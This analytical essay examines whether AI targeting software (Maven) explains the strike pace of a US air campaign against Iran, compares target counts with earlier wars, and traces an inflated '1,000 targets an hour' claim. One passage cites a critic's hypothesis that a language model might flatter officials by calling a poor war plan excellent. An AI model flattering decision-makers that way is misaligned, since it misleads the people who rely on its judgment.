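A causal mechanism here means an account of why destroying certain things would stop the enemy or make it give in. For some aims this is simple. If US aircraft destroy the factory that makes missile propellant, Iran will build fewer missiles for a while. But reopening the Strait of Hormuz or getting Iran to give up its enriched uranium depends largely on what people in Tehran decide. Maven records objects, places and times, so it is much more useful for aims like reducing missile production.

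Justin Mc, another guest on the podcast, explained the problem using two military planning terms. A high-value target is one the enemy would hate to lose, and a high-payoff target is one whose loss helps the commander achieve a particular aim. Joshi said CENTCOM had destroyed all 16 or 17 of Iran's purpose-built mine-laying boats, but Iran has also prepared to lay mines from traditional fishing boats. A fishing boat is worth very little, but if the aim is to reopen the strait, destroying one that carries mines has a higher payoff than destroying most warships.

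Justin Mc said the software can't make this distinction and commanders have to. That may be slightly too strong, because staffs can adjust at least some of Maven's ranking criteria and could presumably set it to favor boats near the shipping lanes. People would still have to decide that shipping was the priority. They can do this when the commander sets a scenario, which according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* can be as broad as toppling the regime, and again when planners write the war plan. So the objection is mostly about what people contributed at those two steps.

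Joshi also thinks the US used the targeting system for the wrong kind of war. In theory, fast targeting lets an attacker shock the enemy by hitting so many headquarters and radars at once that the enemy can't respond. After the first days in Iran, the shock was gone, and CENTCOM was using the same system to wear Iran down by "eking out more targets".

At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Feldstein said that AI targeting in this war was unique in its scale. Feldstein told O'Connor in November that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war didn't bear this out. Militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, Feldstein said, and the systems don't address whether more strikes lead to strategic success.

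It is harder to show that leaders confused striking more targets with winning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted in the first week that the US had delivered twice the air power of "shock and awe", the opening bombardment of Iraq in 2003. But officials announce numbers like this partly because they are easy to announce, so minutes of their meetings would be much better evidence of what they believed.

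### Counting trucks in Laos

Both Joshi and Baker compare the target counts with Vietnam. Joshi credits the comparison to James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who said the daily totals sounded like the body counts that the US command in Vietnam published. That command did expect to win by killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, but this didn't work, even though the count kept rising.

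In *Kill Chain* (Artificial Bureaucracy, 2026), Baker gives the example of Operation Igloo White. In the late 1960s the US scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle route through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. The sensors picked up sound and vibration and sent the data through relay aircraft to IBM computers in Thailand. The computers predicted where truck convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The program cost about a billion dollars a year.

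The sensors couldn't tell a truck from an ox cart, and the North Vietnamese set them off by playing recordings of engines and herding animals past them. Over the campaign the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, but the CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance flights couldn't find the wrecks.

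Igloo White is a good precedent for Baker's point that nobody outside the program could challenge its figures, but a weaker one for the strategic objection, because the Air Force's count was wrong. Analysts today have far better imagery, and CENTCOM's total may well be roughly right. The Vietnam body count is a closer parallel, because even an accurate count would not have shown that the US was winning.

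Baker finds the same habit in the Second World War, when analysts calculated how many hours of labor Germany lost for each ton of bombs. One British evaluation treated a bomber as an investment that paid for itself on its first raid on a city. Baker argues that the analysts still exercised judgment, but about how to measure the bombing and improve the measurements, and no longer about what the bombing was for.

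Baker traces the military's faith in speed to the Cold War "offsets", a history that Cameron Stanley tells with approval. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, so the Pentagon wanted to make decisions faster than they could. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), which draws on Joshi and Baker, concludes that the Pentagon's use of Maven puts tactics ahead of strategy.

This history suggests another reason speed achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Pentagon pursued all three offsets to counter an enemy that could match or outnumber US forces, but the US already had overwhelming superiority over Iran. Faster decisions helped aircraft catch missile launchers, but a lack of conventional strength was never the main obstacle to achieving the war's political aims.

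The 1999 war over Kosovo supports the objection less clearly. Baker, citing a study by Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer, writes that NATO's commander demanded 2,000 targets, which made it easy to justify hitting anything with some link to the Serbian government. But Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after 78 days of bombing. Historians still argue about how much the bombing contributed, but a target quota evidently doesn't rule out political success.

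### What the bombing achieved

Joshi gives the US "clear credit" for suppressing Iran's ballistic missiles, and says it did much better than in the 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers. In an interview with Mounk (2026), recorded on 18 March, Joshi cited an Israeli military estimate that the attackers had destroyed about 70 percent of Iran's launchers. Joshi said they had also destroyed Iran's navy and hit the factories and supply chains behind the missiles. Joshi expected that Iran would not return to its prewar level of launches within a year, but was less sure about five years.

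The 70 percent figure comes from one of the combatants and dates from the third week of the war. It is also a poor guide to how many missiles were left, because crews can reload launchers. A country with 30 percent of its launchers can still fire every missile it has, but more slowly.

Drones were harder to stop. In mid-March Joshi said Iran was still launching Shahed attack drones at a very high rate, though Gen. Caine had just reported that drone attacks were down 83 percent. Both statements could be true if Iran had launched enormous numbers in the first days.

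The bombing did least about Iran's nuclear program, one of the main official reasons for the war. Before the war, Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to around 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent used in weapons. Most of it lay under rubble at Isfahan and the rest at Natanz and Fordow, sites the US and Israel had bombed in June 2025. As of 18 March, Joshi knew of strikes on the tunnels at Natanz and on a suspected weapons research site near Tehran, but none on Isfahan or Fordow.

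More bombs could have buried the uranium deeper, but getting it out would have required a deal or troops on the ground, however good the targeting software was. Joshi thought a raid would need up to a brigade to hold the perimeter while other troops parachuted in heavy machinery to dig. Doing this at three sites at once, Joshi thought, was "preposterous".

By June reporters were comparing the results with the president's stated aims. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, found that the US had achieved none of them. A day later Price (2026), in *As officials again say Iran war could soon end*, reported more cautiously that some were unfulfilled. The judgment depends largely on how one reads the aims. Iran's missile force was badly damaged, for example, which would meet an aim of weakening it but not of eliminating it.

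The strait is the clearest failure. Joshi said about 89 ships got through in the first half of March, many of them Iranian or under arrangements with Iran. That is about six a day, compared with around a hundred before the war. In late November O'Connor described the strait as "effectively blockaded" and reported that Iran was still attacking the few tankers using it, as well as US forces in the region.

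Damaging Iran's forces doesn't necessarily open shipping lanes. Suppose Iran could once hit ten ships a day, and bombing reduced this to one a week. Even after that cut of almost 99 percent, the owner of a loaded tanker might still refuse to send it through, because one missile could kill the crew. To reopen the strait by force, the US would have to convince shipowners and insurers that the remaining danger was small, and an occasional hit would be enough to convince them otherwise.

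The government in Tehran also survived, under Khamenei's son. Associated Press' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported in late August that no way out of the war was in sight, although Trump had repeatedly declared victory. According to O'Connor, Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterms.

### The July target list

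The best evidence that the US was running out of useful targets comes from July, when, according to O'Connor, Adm. Cooper told officials in Washington that CENTCOM's designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". The original Axios report was narrower. According to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which summarizes it, Cooper meant the targets for a two-week campaign around the strait. About 20 percent of the targets that the US had identified for Epic Fury remained, which is about 3,250 if the 13,000 targets struck in the spring were the other 80 percent.

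Cooper reportedly said the two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, and he saw no purpose in continuing without a decision to resume major combat and hit the remaining 20 percent. Trump paused the strikes on Friday 24 July. The Axios text, reposted in Ya Libnan's *U.S. CENTCOM commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), called Cooper's recommendation to halt the bombing an acknowledgment of the limits to what air power can accomplish.

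The account rests on two anonymous sources, and CENTCOM declined to comment. The target list was also only one reason for the pause. Gen. Caine had warned that the US was short of the interceptors that protect its forces and allies from missiles, and Omani officials were on their way to Tehran for talks.

This episode supports Joshi more than Feldstein. The bombing had achieved all it could, and the strait was still not safely open. But the commander, who had access to all this software, understood that destroying many targets was not the same as winning, and advised the president to stop.

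A staff can also lengthen a list by changing what it counts as a target. After the July pause, CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say* reported plans to hit Iran's energy infrastructure, although there was no final decision. Israel had faced a similar shortage in its 34-day war in Lebanon in 2006, when its generals complained that "the bank has run out of targets". According to The Economist, military intelligence responded by extending the methods it used against air defenses to all kinds of targets. Israel brought thousands of Iranian targets to the joint planning for this war. That solved the shortage, but it didn't establish which targets would end a war.

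### How much of this is the software's fault

Supporters of the software can reasonably reply that military commanders are responsible for carrying out missions, while the president and his advisers are responsible for choosing the war's aims. In 38 days US forces struck most of the targets they had identified, and Joshi, a severe critic of the war, called the US and Israel "extremely successful at the military level". If the aims were confused or out of reach, a slower targeting system would not have fixed them. Tony Stark, another speaker on the podcast, said Maven does the dull work that used to leave intelligence officers sleepless and hallucinating, and that nobody should expect it to bring victory closer. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do.

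The worst planning failures that Joshi describes had nothing to do with AI. The Navy removed its dedicated minesweepers from the Gulf in January, a month before the US attacked Iran, which had mined those waters before. Someone who had served in the Fifth Fleet told Joshi that clearing a heavily mined strait would need several more helicopter squadrons, which would take about a month to arrive.

Earlier air campaigns drew the same complaint without any AI, which suggests that AI isn't the main cause of the problem. O'Connor compares Cooper's problem in July with remarks by Gen. Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo and writes that strategic air power, "even AI-aided", had failed yet again. Small Wars Journal's *The First Great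 Compound War* (2026) blames the American assumption that battlefield dominance is enough to produce lasting political success.

The reply is weaker when Maven's promoters claim that it improves command as a whole. The Economist reports that Arnel David, the officer who runs NATO's Maven program, says commanders can use it to simulate how a decision might play out, and that he wants to turn command into a "machine-aided, predictive science". If Maven could simulate how a war might play out, it would be fair to ask what it predicted about the strait, but nobody has shown that CENTCOM used it that way.

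Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, argues in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that language models are bad at strategy, partly because their answers tend to flatter users. He suggests that senior officials might have read in a model's output that a poor plan was excellent. This is possible, but Marcus doesn't claim that it happened.

AI could more plausibly have made it easier to decide to go to war. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, imagines leaders being shown a map full of targets and told that US forces can destroy them all within a week. A president who heard that the same job would take six months might hesitate. Schneider is guessing, but records of the February briefings could test the idea by showing whether the speed of the strikes was part of the case for attacking, and how long anyone spent discussing what Iran would do to the strait.

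## How much of the strike pace was due to AI

Cameron Stanley, Steven Feldstein and Shashank Joshi disagree about what the speed of the US campaign achieved, but all three give AI some credit for the speed, though how much it deserves is hard to say. Stanley gave the House no breakdown of the 13,000 targets he credited to Maven and the War Data Platform. A strike also needs a weapon, something to carry it and a way past the enemy's air defenses. The US had an unusual amount of all three, which can explain most of the first day's total. Maven probably mattered more for the roughly 4,000 targets that appeared while aircraft were in the air.

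### The running total

CENTCOM announced cumulative totals of targets struck throughout the campaign. The earliest appear in IANS's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites* and Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026), and the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported several later ones. Gen. Caine gave the 4 March total at a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Adm. Cooper gave the 25 March total, according to Israel National News. Two more come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and the later *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

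| Date | US targets struck so far | Approximate daily average since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March (24 hours) | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | IANS |
| 3 March (72 hours) | More than 1,700 | 350 | Phillips |
| 4 March (103 hours) | More than 2,000 | 230 | Iran Watch |
| 10 March | More than 5,000 | 500 | Rudaw |
| 16 March | More than 7,000 | 330 | Rudaw |
| 25 March | More than 10,000 | 330 | Israel National News |
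| 28 March | More than 11,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 2 April | More than 12,300 | 260 | Rudaw |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | 180 | CENTCOM |

The daily averages are rough because CENTCOM rounded its totals down. Over the whole campaign, 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day, or about 324 without the first day.

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimated that the US had settled into a sustainable pace of 300 to 500 targets a day. The average was about 380 a day from 4 to 25 March, within that range, and about 290 over the next eight days, slightly below it.

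Officials gave different totals on 25 March. Cooper said US forces had hit their 10,000th target "just hours ago", while the White House press secretary said "over 9,000", according to Dawn's *‘Operation Epic Fury has been a resounding military triumph’, claims White House* (2026). The press secretary was probably using an older number.

The 13,000 figure has a similar problem. CENTCOM had already passed it by 6 April. Two days later Caine gave "more than 13,000" as the total for all 38 days, although Hegseth said at the same briefing that US forces had carried out more than 800 strikes on the last night alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). The true average may therefore have been somewhat higher than 342 a day.

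### What the US was counting

The 13,000 targets may not be 13,000 different places. Klare cites a White House list that includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones. In his written testimony, Cooper gave the same two numbers, but as counts of strikes on command-and-control structures and weapons factories. His 13,500 strikes may well be a slightly updated version of the White House's 13,000 targets. If CENTCOM counted each strike as a target, a factory it bombed on three days would count as three targets.

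Many of the "targets" in the US count were probably single aim points, the exact spots where planners want a weapon to land. Cooper said that in under 100 hours US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, according to Israel National News. That could be little more than one munition per target, and a large headquarters usually needs several bombs.

Two days into the war, Caine gave a very different figure, saying US forces had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance, according to Iran Watch. This is hard to believe if he meant bombs and missiles, because US and allied aircraft used 29,199 munitions in the whole 2003 campaign against Iraq, according to Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003).

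The US totals exclude Israel's attacks. Israel said it hit 500 targets on the first day, and Aaj News' *US and Israel sustain air campaign on Iran after three weeks* (2026), citing CSIS data, lists more than 750 Israeli strikes, rather than targets, that day. Some reports mixed up the two countries' totals. For example, Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* credited Cooper's 2,000 targets to US and Israeli forces together.

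### Comparison with other air campaigns

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the US and Israel together hit about 1,000 targets a day at the start, more than in any other recent US or Israeli campaign. Israel had not published a full count, so Airwars assumed that Israel kept hitting 500 targets a day, as it had on the first day.

The picture changes if each country is counted separately. The table uses Airwars' figures for the earlier campaigns.

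| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US in Iran, first four days | About 2,000 | 500 |
| US in Iran, first 25 days | About 10,000 | 400 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day, 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Israel in Lebanon, about two months, 2024 | 12,500 | About 200 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days, 2025 | 900 | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 20 |
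| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | Just over 3,000 | About 16 |

Israel hit more targets on its first day in Lebanon than the US did on its first day in Iran. It also kept up a slightly faster pace in Gaza for more than three weeks. Both places border Israel, so its aircraft could rearm and fly again much more quickly than American aircraft attacking Iran.

Airwars takes the high US numbers as a sign that AI was helping to fill the target lists. It notes that before October 2023 air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day. It also cites the Israeli magazine +972, which reported that Israel's air force used to run out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora then found new targets much faster. This is a good explanation for a long campaign in a small territory, but Iran is far larger and has hundreds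 of bases, factories and air defense sites that analysts could list without such a system.

CENTCOM had been using Maven for at least a year when it ran the 2025 campaign in Yemen, but it struck only about 20 targets a day there. The US had fewer targets to hit in Yemen than in Iran, and it sent fewer forces. Maven may have helped in both campaigns, but having it was not enough to produce hundreds of strikes a day.

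### Was the first day a tenfold gain?

The boldest claim about the first day comes from CSIS, whose explainer on Maven says the software helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". That implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, for which CSIS gives no source.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the obvious comparison because the US had no software like Maven then. Airwars quotes the US military as saying that the first 24 hours in Iran were roughly "double the scale" of the first 24 hours in 2003, in terms of firepower. If the number of targets had risen tenfold while firepower doubled, each target in 2026 would have received a fifth as much firepower as in 2003. More accurate bombs could explain some of that drop, but 68 percent of the munitions in 2003 were already guided by laser or satellite.

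Counts from 2003 make the claim look even less likely. On 21 March 2003 coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* puts the coalition's opening attacks at about 1,400 aim points. If each target had four aim points on average, the coalition would have struck 350 targets, and the first day in Iran would be about three times that. A tenfold increase would require an average of about 14 aim points per target in 2003. If CENTCOM's "targets" in Iran were mostly single aim points, there may have been no increase.

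A US-led air force without Maven also kept up a fast pace for the rest of the 2003 campaign. Air Force Magazine (2003) lists 19,898 attacks in about a month, which is more than 600 a day. About 78 percent of them supported ground troops, who could often point out the enemy, so the work differed from bombing Iran.

The claim fits 1991 better. Airwars writes that Operation Desert Storm, the first US air campaign against Iraq, opened with strikes on 150 separate targets. The first day in Iran was about seven times as large. But much of that increase came from more accurate bombs. Laser-guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the bombs dropped in 1991, and crews often had to drop many unguided bombs to destroy one building. With satellite guidance, one aircraft can attack several buildings on a single flight.

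CSIS may have taken the number from a claim about targeting speed. Later in the explainer, it says that computer vision made targeting ten times faster. A staff could well prepare each target ten times faster and still strike only two or three times as many targets, because it doesn't get ten times as many aircraft.

### Forces, air defenses and old lists

The US spent the 30 days before the war moving forces to the region. Cooper counted 200 fighters, two aircraft carriers and more than 50,000 troops in the first week. By late March, Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated from flight tracking and satellite images that nearly 300 US fighters had deployed.

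Software could not have made up for a shortage of aircraft and missiles. By a rough calculation, 200 fighters each flying once a day with four guided bombs can hit 800 aim points. Bombers, ships and rocket launchers could plausibly have supplied the other 200 needed for the first day's total. The Navy fired 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first month, compared with 288 in all of Desert Storm, according to CSIS figures in Stars and Stripes (2026).

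Iran's air defenses also collapsed quickly. A legal scholar of air warfare wrote in Just Security that the US had air supremacy, which let it strike "with relative impunity". On 4 March, Caine said CENTCOM was switching from long-range missiles to bombs that aircraft drop over the target, which are much cheaper and more plentiful. Hegseth announced the same day that more bombers and fighters were arriving. The average then rose from about 230 targets a day to about 500. Better targeting could have contributed, but the switch to bombs and the additional aircraft are the simpler explanation.

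Target lists prepared in advance also help explain the pace. On 2 March Caine said the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against "this particular target set", and that US forces had struck "hundreds of pre-planned targets". Newman's *The Iraqi File* describes similar preparation before 2003, when the military spent months building dossiers on Iraqi targets, including the best weapon for each and the likely damage nearby.

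Maven may have helped to write these lists, as The Washington Post's sources suggested, so the lists and AI are not entirely separate explanations for the strike pace. But staffs build such lists over months and don't need to do it quickly. If AI cut the work on a missile factory's file from three weeks to one in 2025, for example, the factory would have been on the list on 28 February even without AI.

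Israel also carried out a large part of the attacks. Caine's map showed Israel attacking mainly in the north of Iran and the United States in the south. "We take certain targets, they take certain targets," Hegseth said. Israel's attacks don't count toward the 13,000, but they destroyed air defenses and missile launchers that US forces would otherwise have had to find and bomb.

### Where speed matters more

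AI should make more difference in dynamic targeting than in deliberate targeting. If software saves staff two hours in preparing a strike on an airfield, the strike may still happen at the same time because the aircraft was already due to take off at midnight. For a missile launcher that moves every 40 minutes, saving two hours can determine whether there is a strike at all.

Training and organization can save hours even without AI tools. When the US hunted Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, it normally took several hours to process the intelligence, pass it on and get aircraft into the air, according to *The Iraqi File*. By then the launcher had moved. To prepare for the 2003 war, the Air Force rehearsed the hunt three or four times at a base in Nevada, with a special team for urgent targets. Iraq launched no Scuds during that war.

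About 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were dynamic, which the Pentagon defined as targets that appear once aircraft are in the air. That is 31 percent, or about 105 a day. Caine said rapid command-and-control systems had allowed US forces to address them immediately, IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* reported. He didn't name Maven there, but it is supposed to speed up this kind of work.

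The 2003 and 2026 target counts are not directly comparable because they use different definitions. The number in Iran was nearly five times the 842 targets (156 "time-sensitive" and 686 "dynamic") that US and allied aircraft attacked in the 2003 war. But in 2003 "dynamic" meant mobile targets of high importance, which excluded most of the roughly 15,600 attacks in support of ground troops. Many of those must also have been on targets that appeared after takeoff, so by the 2026 definition the total for 2003 might have been several thousand.

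If CENTCOM had hit only a quarter as many dynamic targets in Iran without AI (1,000 instead of 4,000), the campaign total would have been about 10,000, or 263 a day, which is 23 percent below the actual pace. The difference would be smaller if the spare aircraft had bombed targets from the list instead, and larger if AI also sped up the work on fixed sites. The one-quarter figure is only a guess, but even a very large effect on dynamic targeting would leave most of the campaign's pace unexplained.

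Software also can't find a launcher outside sensor coverage. Caine said on 4 March that much of the US surveillance force was hunting missile launchers and drones. More US surveillance drones over western Iran might have added as many dynamic targets as faster software did.

### Why the pace fell after the first day

The US struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and about 350 on each of the next two. The first day used missiles that ships had brought to the region for the attack, rested crews, and a target list that planners had refined for months. No air force can repeat that every day, so the drop doesn't mean that Maven stopped working or that the staff ran out of ideas. The pace of Israel's campaign in Lebanon fell even more steeply, from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 per day later that week.

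Small Wars Journal attributes the later pace to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and "target development cycles", the time staffs need to prepare new targets. AI can shorten only the last. If preparing targets had been the main limit, faster software should have helped the US stay closer to its first-day total.

CENTCOM reported more than 6,500 combat flights by 16 March and more than 13,000 by 2 April, according to Rudaw. The periods before and after 16 March each lasted about 17 days, so US forces flew about 380 times a day in both. The number of targets fell from about 410 a day in the first period to about 310 in the second.

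The US was therefore flying as much as before but hitting fewer targets. Good targets may have been getting harder to find, which would make AI more valuable in the later weeks, though apparently not enough to stop the decline. Aircraft may also have spent more time over Iran waiting for launchers to come out, or US forces may have fired fewer missiles from ships and the ground, which hit targets without adding flights. The flight counts don't separate strike aircraft from tankers and surveillance planes, so they can't show which explanation is right.

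### The largest AI-assisted US air campaign

Epic Fury was probably the largest US air campaign in which staffs used AI. Among the US campaigns Airwars compared, the next largest since Project Maven began was in Yemen, and it hit about one-thirteenth as many targets. US forces were still bombing the Islamic State when they first tried Maven's detection models, but the software was then only an experiment.

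However, the claim isn't very informative, because "AI-assisted" can mean almost anything. If it includes using Maven to look up an airfield that had been on file since 2005, nearly all 13,000 targets could qualify. If it includes only targets that a model found and no analyst had listed, the number could be a few thousand or a few dozen. Pigman (2026) writes in *AI at war* that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role in the pace of the strikes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

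### Finding the bottleneck

To measure AI's contribution, investigators would need to know what limited the pace of strikes. Suppose the staff could approve 600 targets a day but the aircraft could hit only 340. Software that doubled approvals would then lengthen the queue of targets without increasing the pace. But if aircraft were returning with unused bombs for lack of approved targets, faster approval would lead to more strikes.

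CENTCOM's records could show which was more common. Maven's target board should have the time each target entered the list and the time of each later decision, and the air tasking orders would show when a weapon became available. A daily count of approved targets still waiting for an aircraft would be especially useful. For dynamic targets, investigators would also want to know whether a detection model or a person spotted the object first, and how many launchers escaped before anyone could approve a strike.

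The only public hint about the queue is that 20 percent of Epic Fury's targets reportedly remained in July. If most of those were already on the list in early April, US staffs were finding fixed targets at least as fast as US forces could strike them. But US forces may have left some alone for political reasons, such as Trump's wish to keep strikes on power plants as a threat.

The Army's exercise suggests that Maven mainly saves staff. If so, even complete strike records might not show its main benefit, because CENTCOM might have struck the same 13,000 targets in 38 days without Maven by bringing in a few thousand more analysts. Comparing CENTCOM's staffing in 2026 with that of the 2003 headquarters would show whether it avoided needing those extra analysts.

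## Where the figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour comes from

The figure of 1,000 targets an hour began as something Army leaders hoped their soldiers would one day achieve. No public measurement shows Maven working at this speed in Iran or anywhere else, but articles about the war often present it as what the software can do. Sandboxx writes that Maven can "nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes per hour". Admirers quote the figure as proof of Maven's power, and critics as proof that nobody can check its output.

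### A goal from Army exercises

The goal comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. According to the Department of War, the series started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now takes place three times a year. Participants practice the whole sequence of finding and identifying possible targets, discarding those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. They start with basic simulations and work up to live rounds against practice targets.

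In the first live test, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, then sent its location to a Marine missile system. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, deputy commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, said that passing on the target took 743 minutes (more than 12 hours), and that by August 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Besides greater speed, the corps wanted software and AI to lead to "better decisions and outcomes" at a round in early 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023).

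The figure of 1,000 an hour seems to have first appeared in August 2024, in Probasco's study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco wrote that Army leaders "hope" to use Maven to achieve a new vision, in which firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets".

The original figure refers to decisions by military units, including rejections, not recommendations by software. An officer who dismissed 990 false detections and chose ten targets would have made 1,000 decisions. At ten false detections per square kilometer, the rate once reported for Ukraine, a staff could make 1,000 decisions without finding a target, by rejecting the rocks and sheds that software had mistaken for targets across 100 square kilometers.

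The goal also makes more sense for an Army corps than for the campaign in Iran. The 18th Airborne Corps commands four divisions, and in a large land war it might face thousands of enemy vehicles at once. US forces struck about 14 targets an hour in Iran on average.

### How the goal became a fact

The wording started to change within weeks. The Army Times headline said that small teams might "probe" 1,000 targets per hour. The article called this the "ultimate goal" and quoted a sentence from the CSET study about "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", but the published study does not contain that sentence. "Probe" is vague, but it could include looking at a target and rejecting it. Polygon Journal's *US Army Explores an AI System Capable of Targeting 1,000 Objectives* said that small teams could "strike up to 1,000 targets per hour", which excludes that possibility.

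In February 2026, about three weeks before the war, TokenRing's syndicated article *The Age of Hyper-War* (2026) said that the corps had achieved 1,000 targets per hour in an exercise the previous December. It used the phrase "probe and process" and attributed to the same exercise the comparison between 20 soldiers and 2,000 that CSET had published in 2024. The article seems more likely to have attached old claims to a new exercise than to have reported the result of a new test.

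After the war began, Kevin Baker's essay in Artificial Bureaucracy correctly called the figure a "stated goal". But a summary of the essay's Guardian version, reposted in *Following up on bombing of Al Minab* (Tom, 2026), said that Maven "now processes up to 1,000 targeting decisions an hour".

Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, made the strongest claim. It described the 1,000 decisions as an objective, then wrote that Adm. Cooper had "seemingly confirmed the benchmark has been reached" when he said work that once took hours or days now took seconds.

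Cooper did not confirm this figure. In the statement quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he gave no hourly rate and didn't say which processes he meant. The time a job takes also doesn't determine how many jobs a staff finishes in an hour. A car factory may need a day to build each car and still finish one every minute, because it works on hundreds at once. Conversely, if software collects the data on a target in five seconds but the only lawyer needs ten minutes to review it, the staff can finish only six targets an hour.

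Cooper probably knew about the goal. In August 2024, when he was CENTCOM's deputy commander, he gave the keynote at a CSET event on Probasco's study. If his staff had reached 1,000 decisions an hour in Iran, his March video would have been an obvious place to say so, though he might have wanted to keep the number secret.

Some of the confusion comes from other figures of about 1,000. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* mentions both 1,000 strike options on the first day and a "mantra" of 1,000 decisions within an hour. A thousand a day is only about 42 an hour, so the first-day figures don't confirm the hourly one, though a reader could easily think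 they do.

### What 1,000 an hour would mean

A staff that made 1,000 decisions an hour would make one every 3.6 seconds, or 24,000 a day. If every decision led to a strike, the staff would cover the campaign's 13,000 targets in 13 hours. Over 38 days it would make 912,000 decisions, about 70 for each target US forces struck.

The figure of 3.6 seconds per decision applies to the whole staff, but East Post wrongly reports it as the time each operator has. Baker divides the work among 20 people, which gives each person 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to reject a rock as a target, but it is very little time to approve an attack on a building in a town.

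People may not have to make all 1,000 decisions. Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the process Manson studied in 2023 and 2024 involved humans at six points. With Maven, computers replaced them at three of those points and left them only supervising at a fourth. The public version of the goal doesn't specify whether automatic rejections count toward the 1,000. If they do, officers would have more time for the other decisions.

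Even if the rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour had been measured, it would be weak evidence of the rate of strikes. At the October 2021 exercise, participants scanned possible targets across 7,200 square kilometers, from Virginia to Georgia, and dropped two bombs, according to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021). Software can also recommend the same object many times. If a drone films an airfield with 50 parked aircraft and the software flags each one every three minutes, it will produce 1,000 recommendations an hour for the same 50 aircraft.

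### Twenty people against two thousand

The comparison that CSIS calls the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity also comes from Probasco's study. According to the study, the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the "performance" of the cell of more than two thousand people that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Probasco doesn't define performance. It could mean the number of targets per day, the minutes per target or the share of targets destroyed. The study's online summary refers to "artillery firing efficiency", so it was probably about speed or volume. Later versions are more specific. Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers had managed the same "workload". Palantir's Chad Wahlquist, quoted by Sandboxx, described the 2003 staff as "2,000 intelligence officers". The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target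 detection wins as growth surges* reports that Palantir also uses the comparison to promote Maven.

The study gives no data or reference for the comparison, and no accuracy score for either cell. Probasco's team wanted to learn how the Army and its contractors had managed to build Maven, not to test the comparison. The corps was a partner in the project and supplied data and access. Probasco may well have reported the corps' finding faithfully, but the corps was assessing its own exercise. Its commander at the time, Lt. Gen. Erik Kurilla, had judged the project by the efficiency of targeting.

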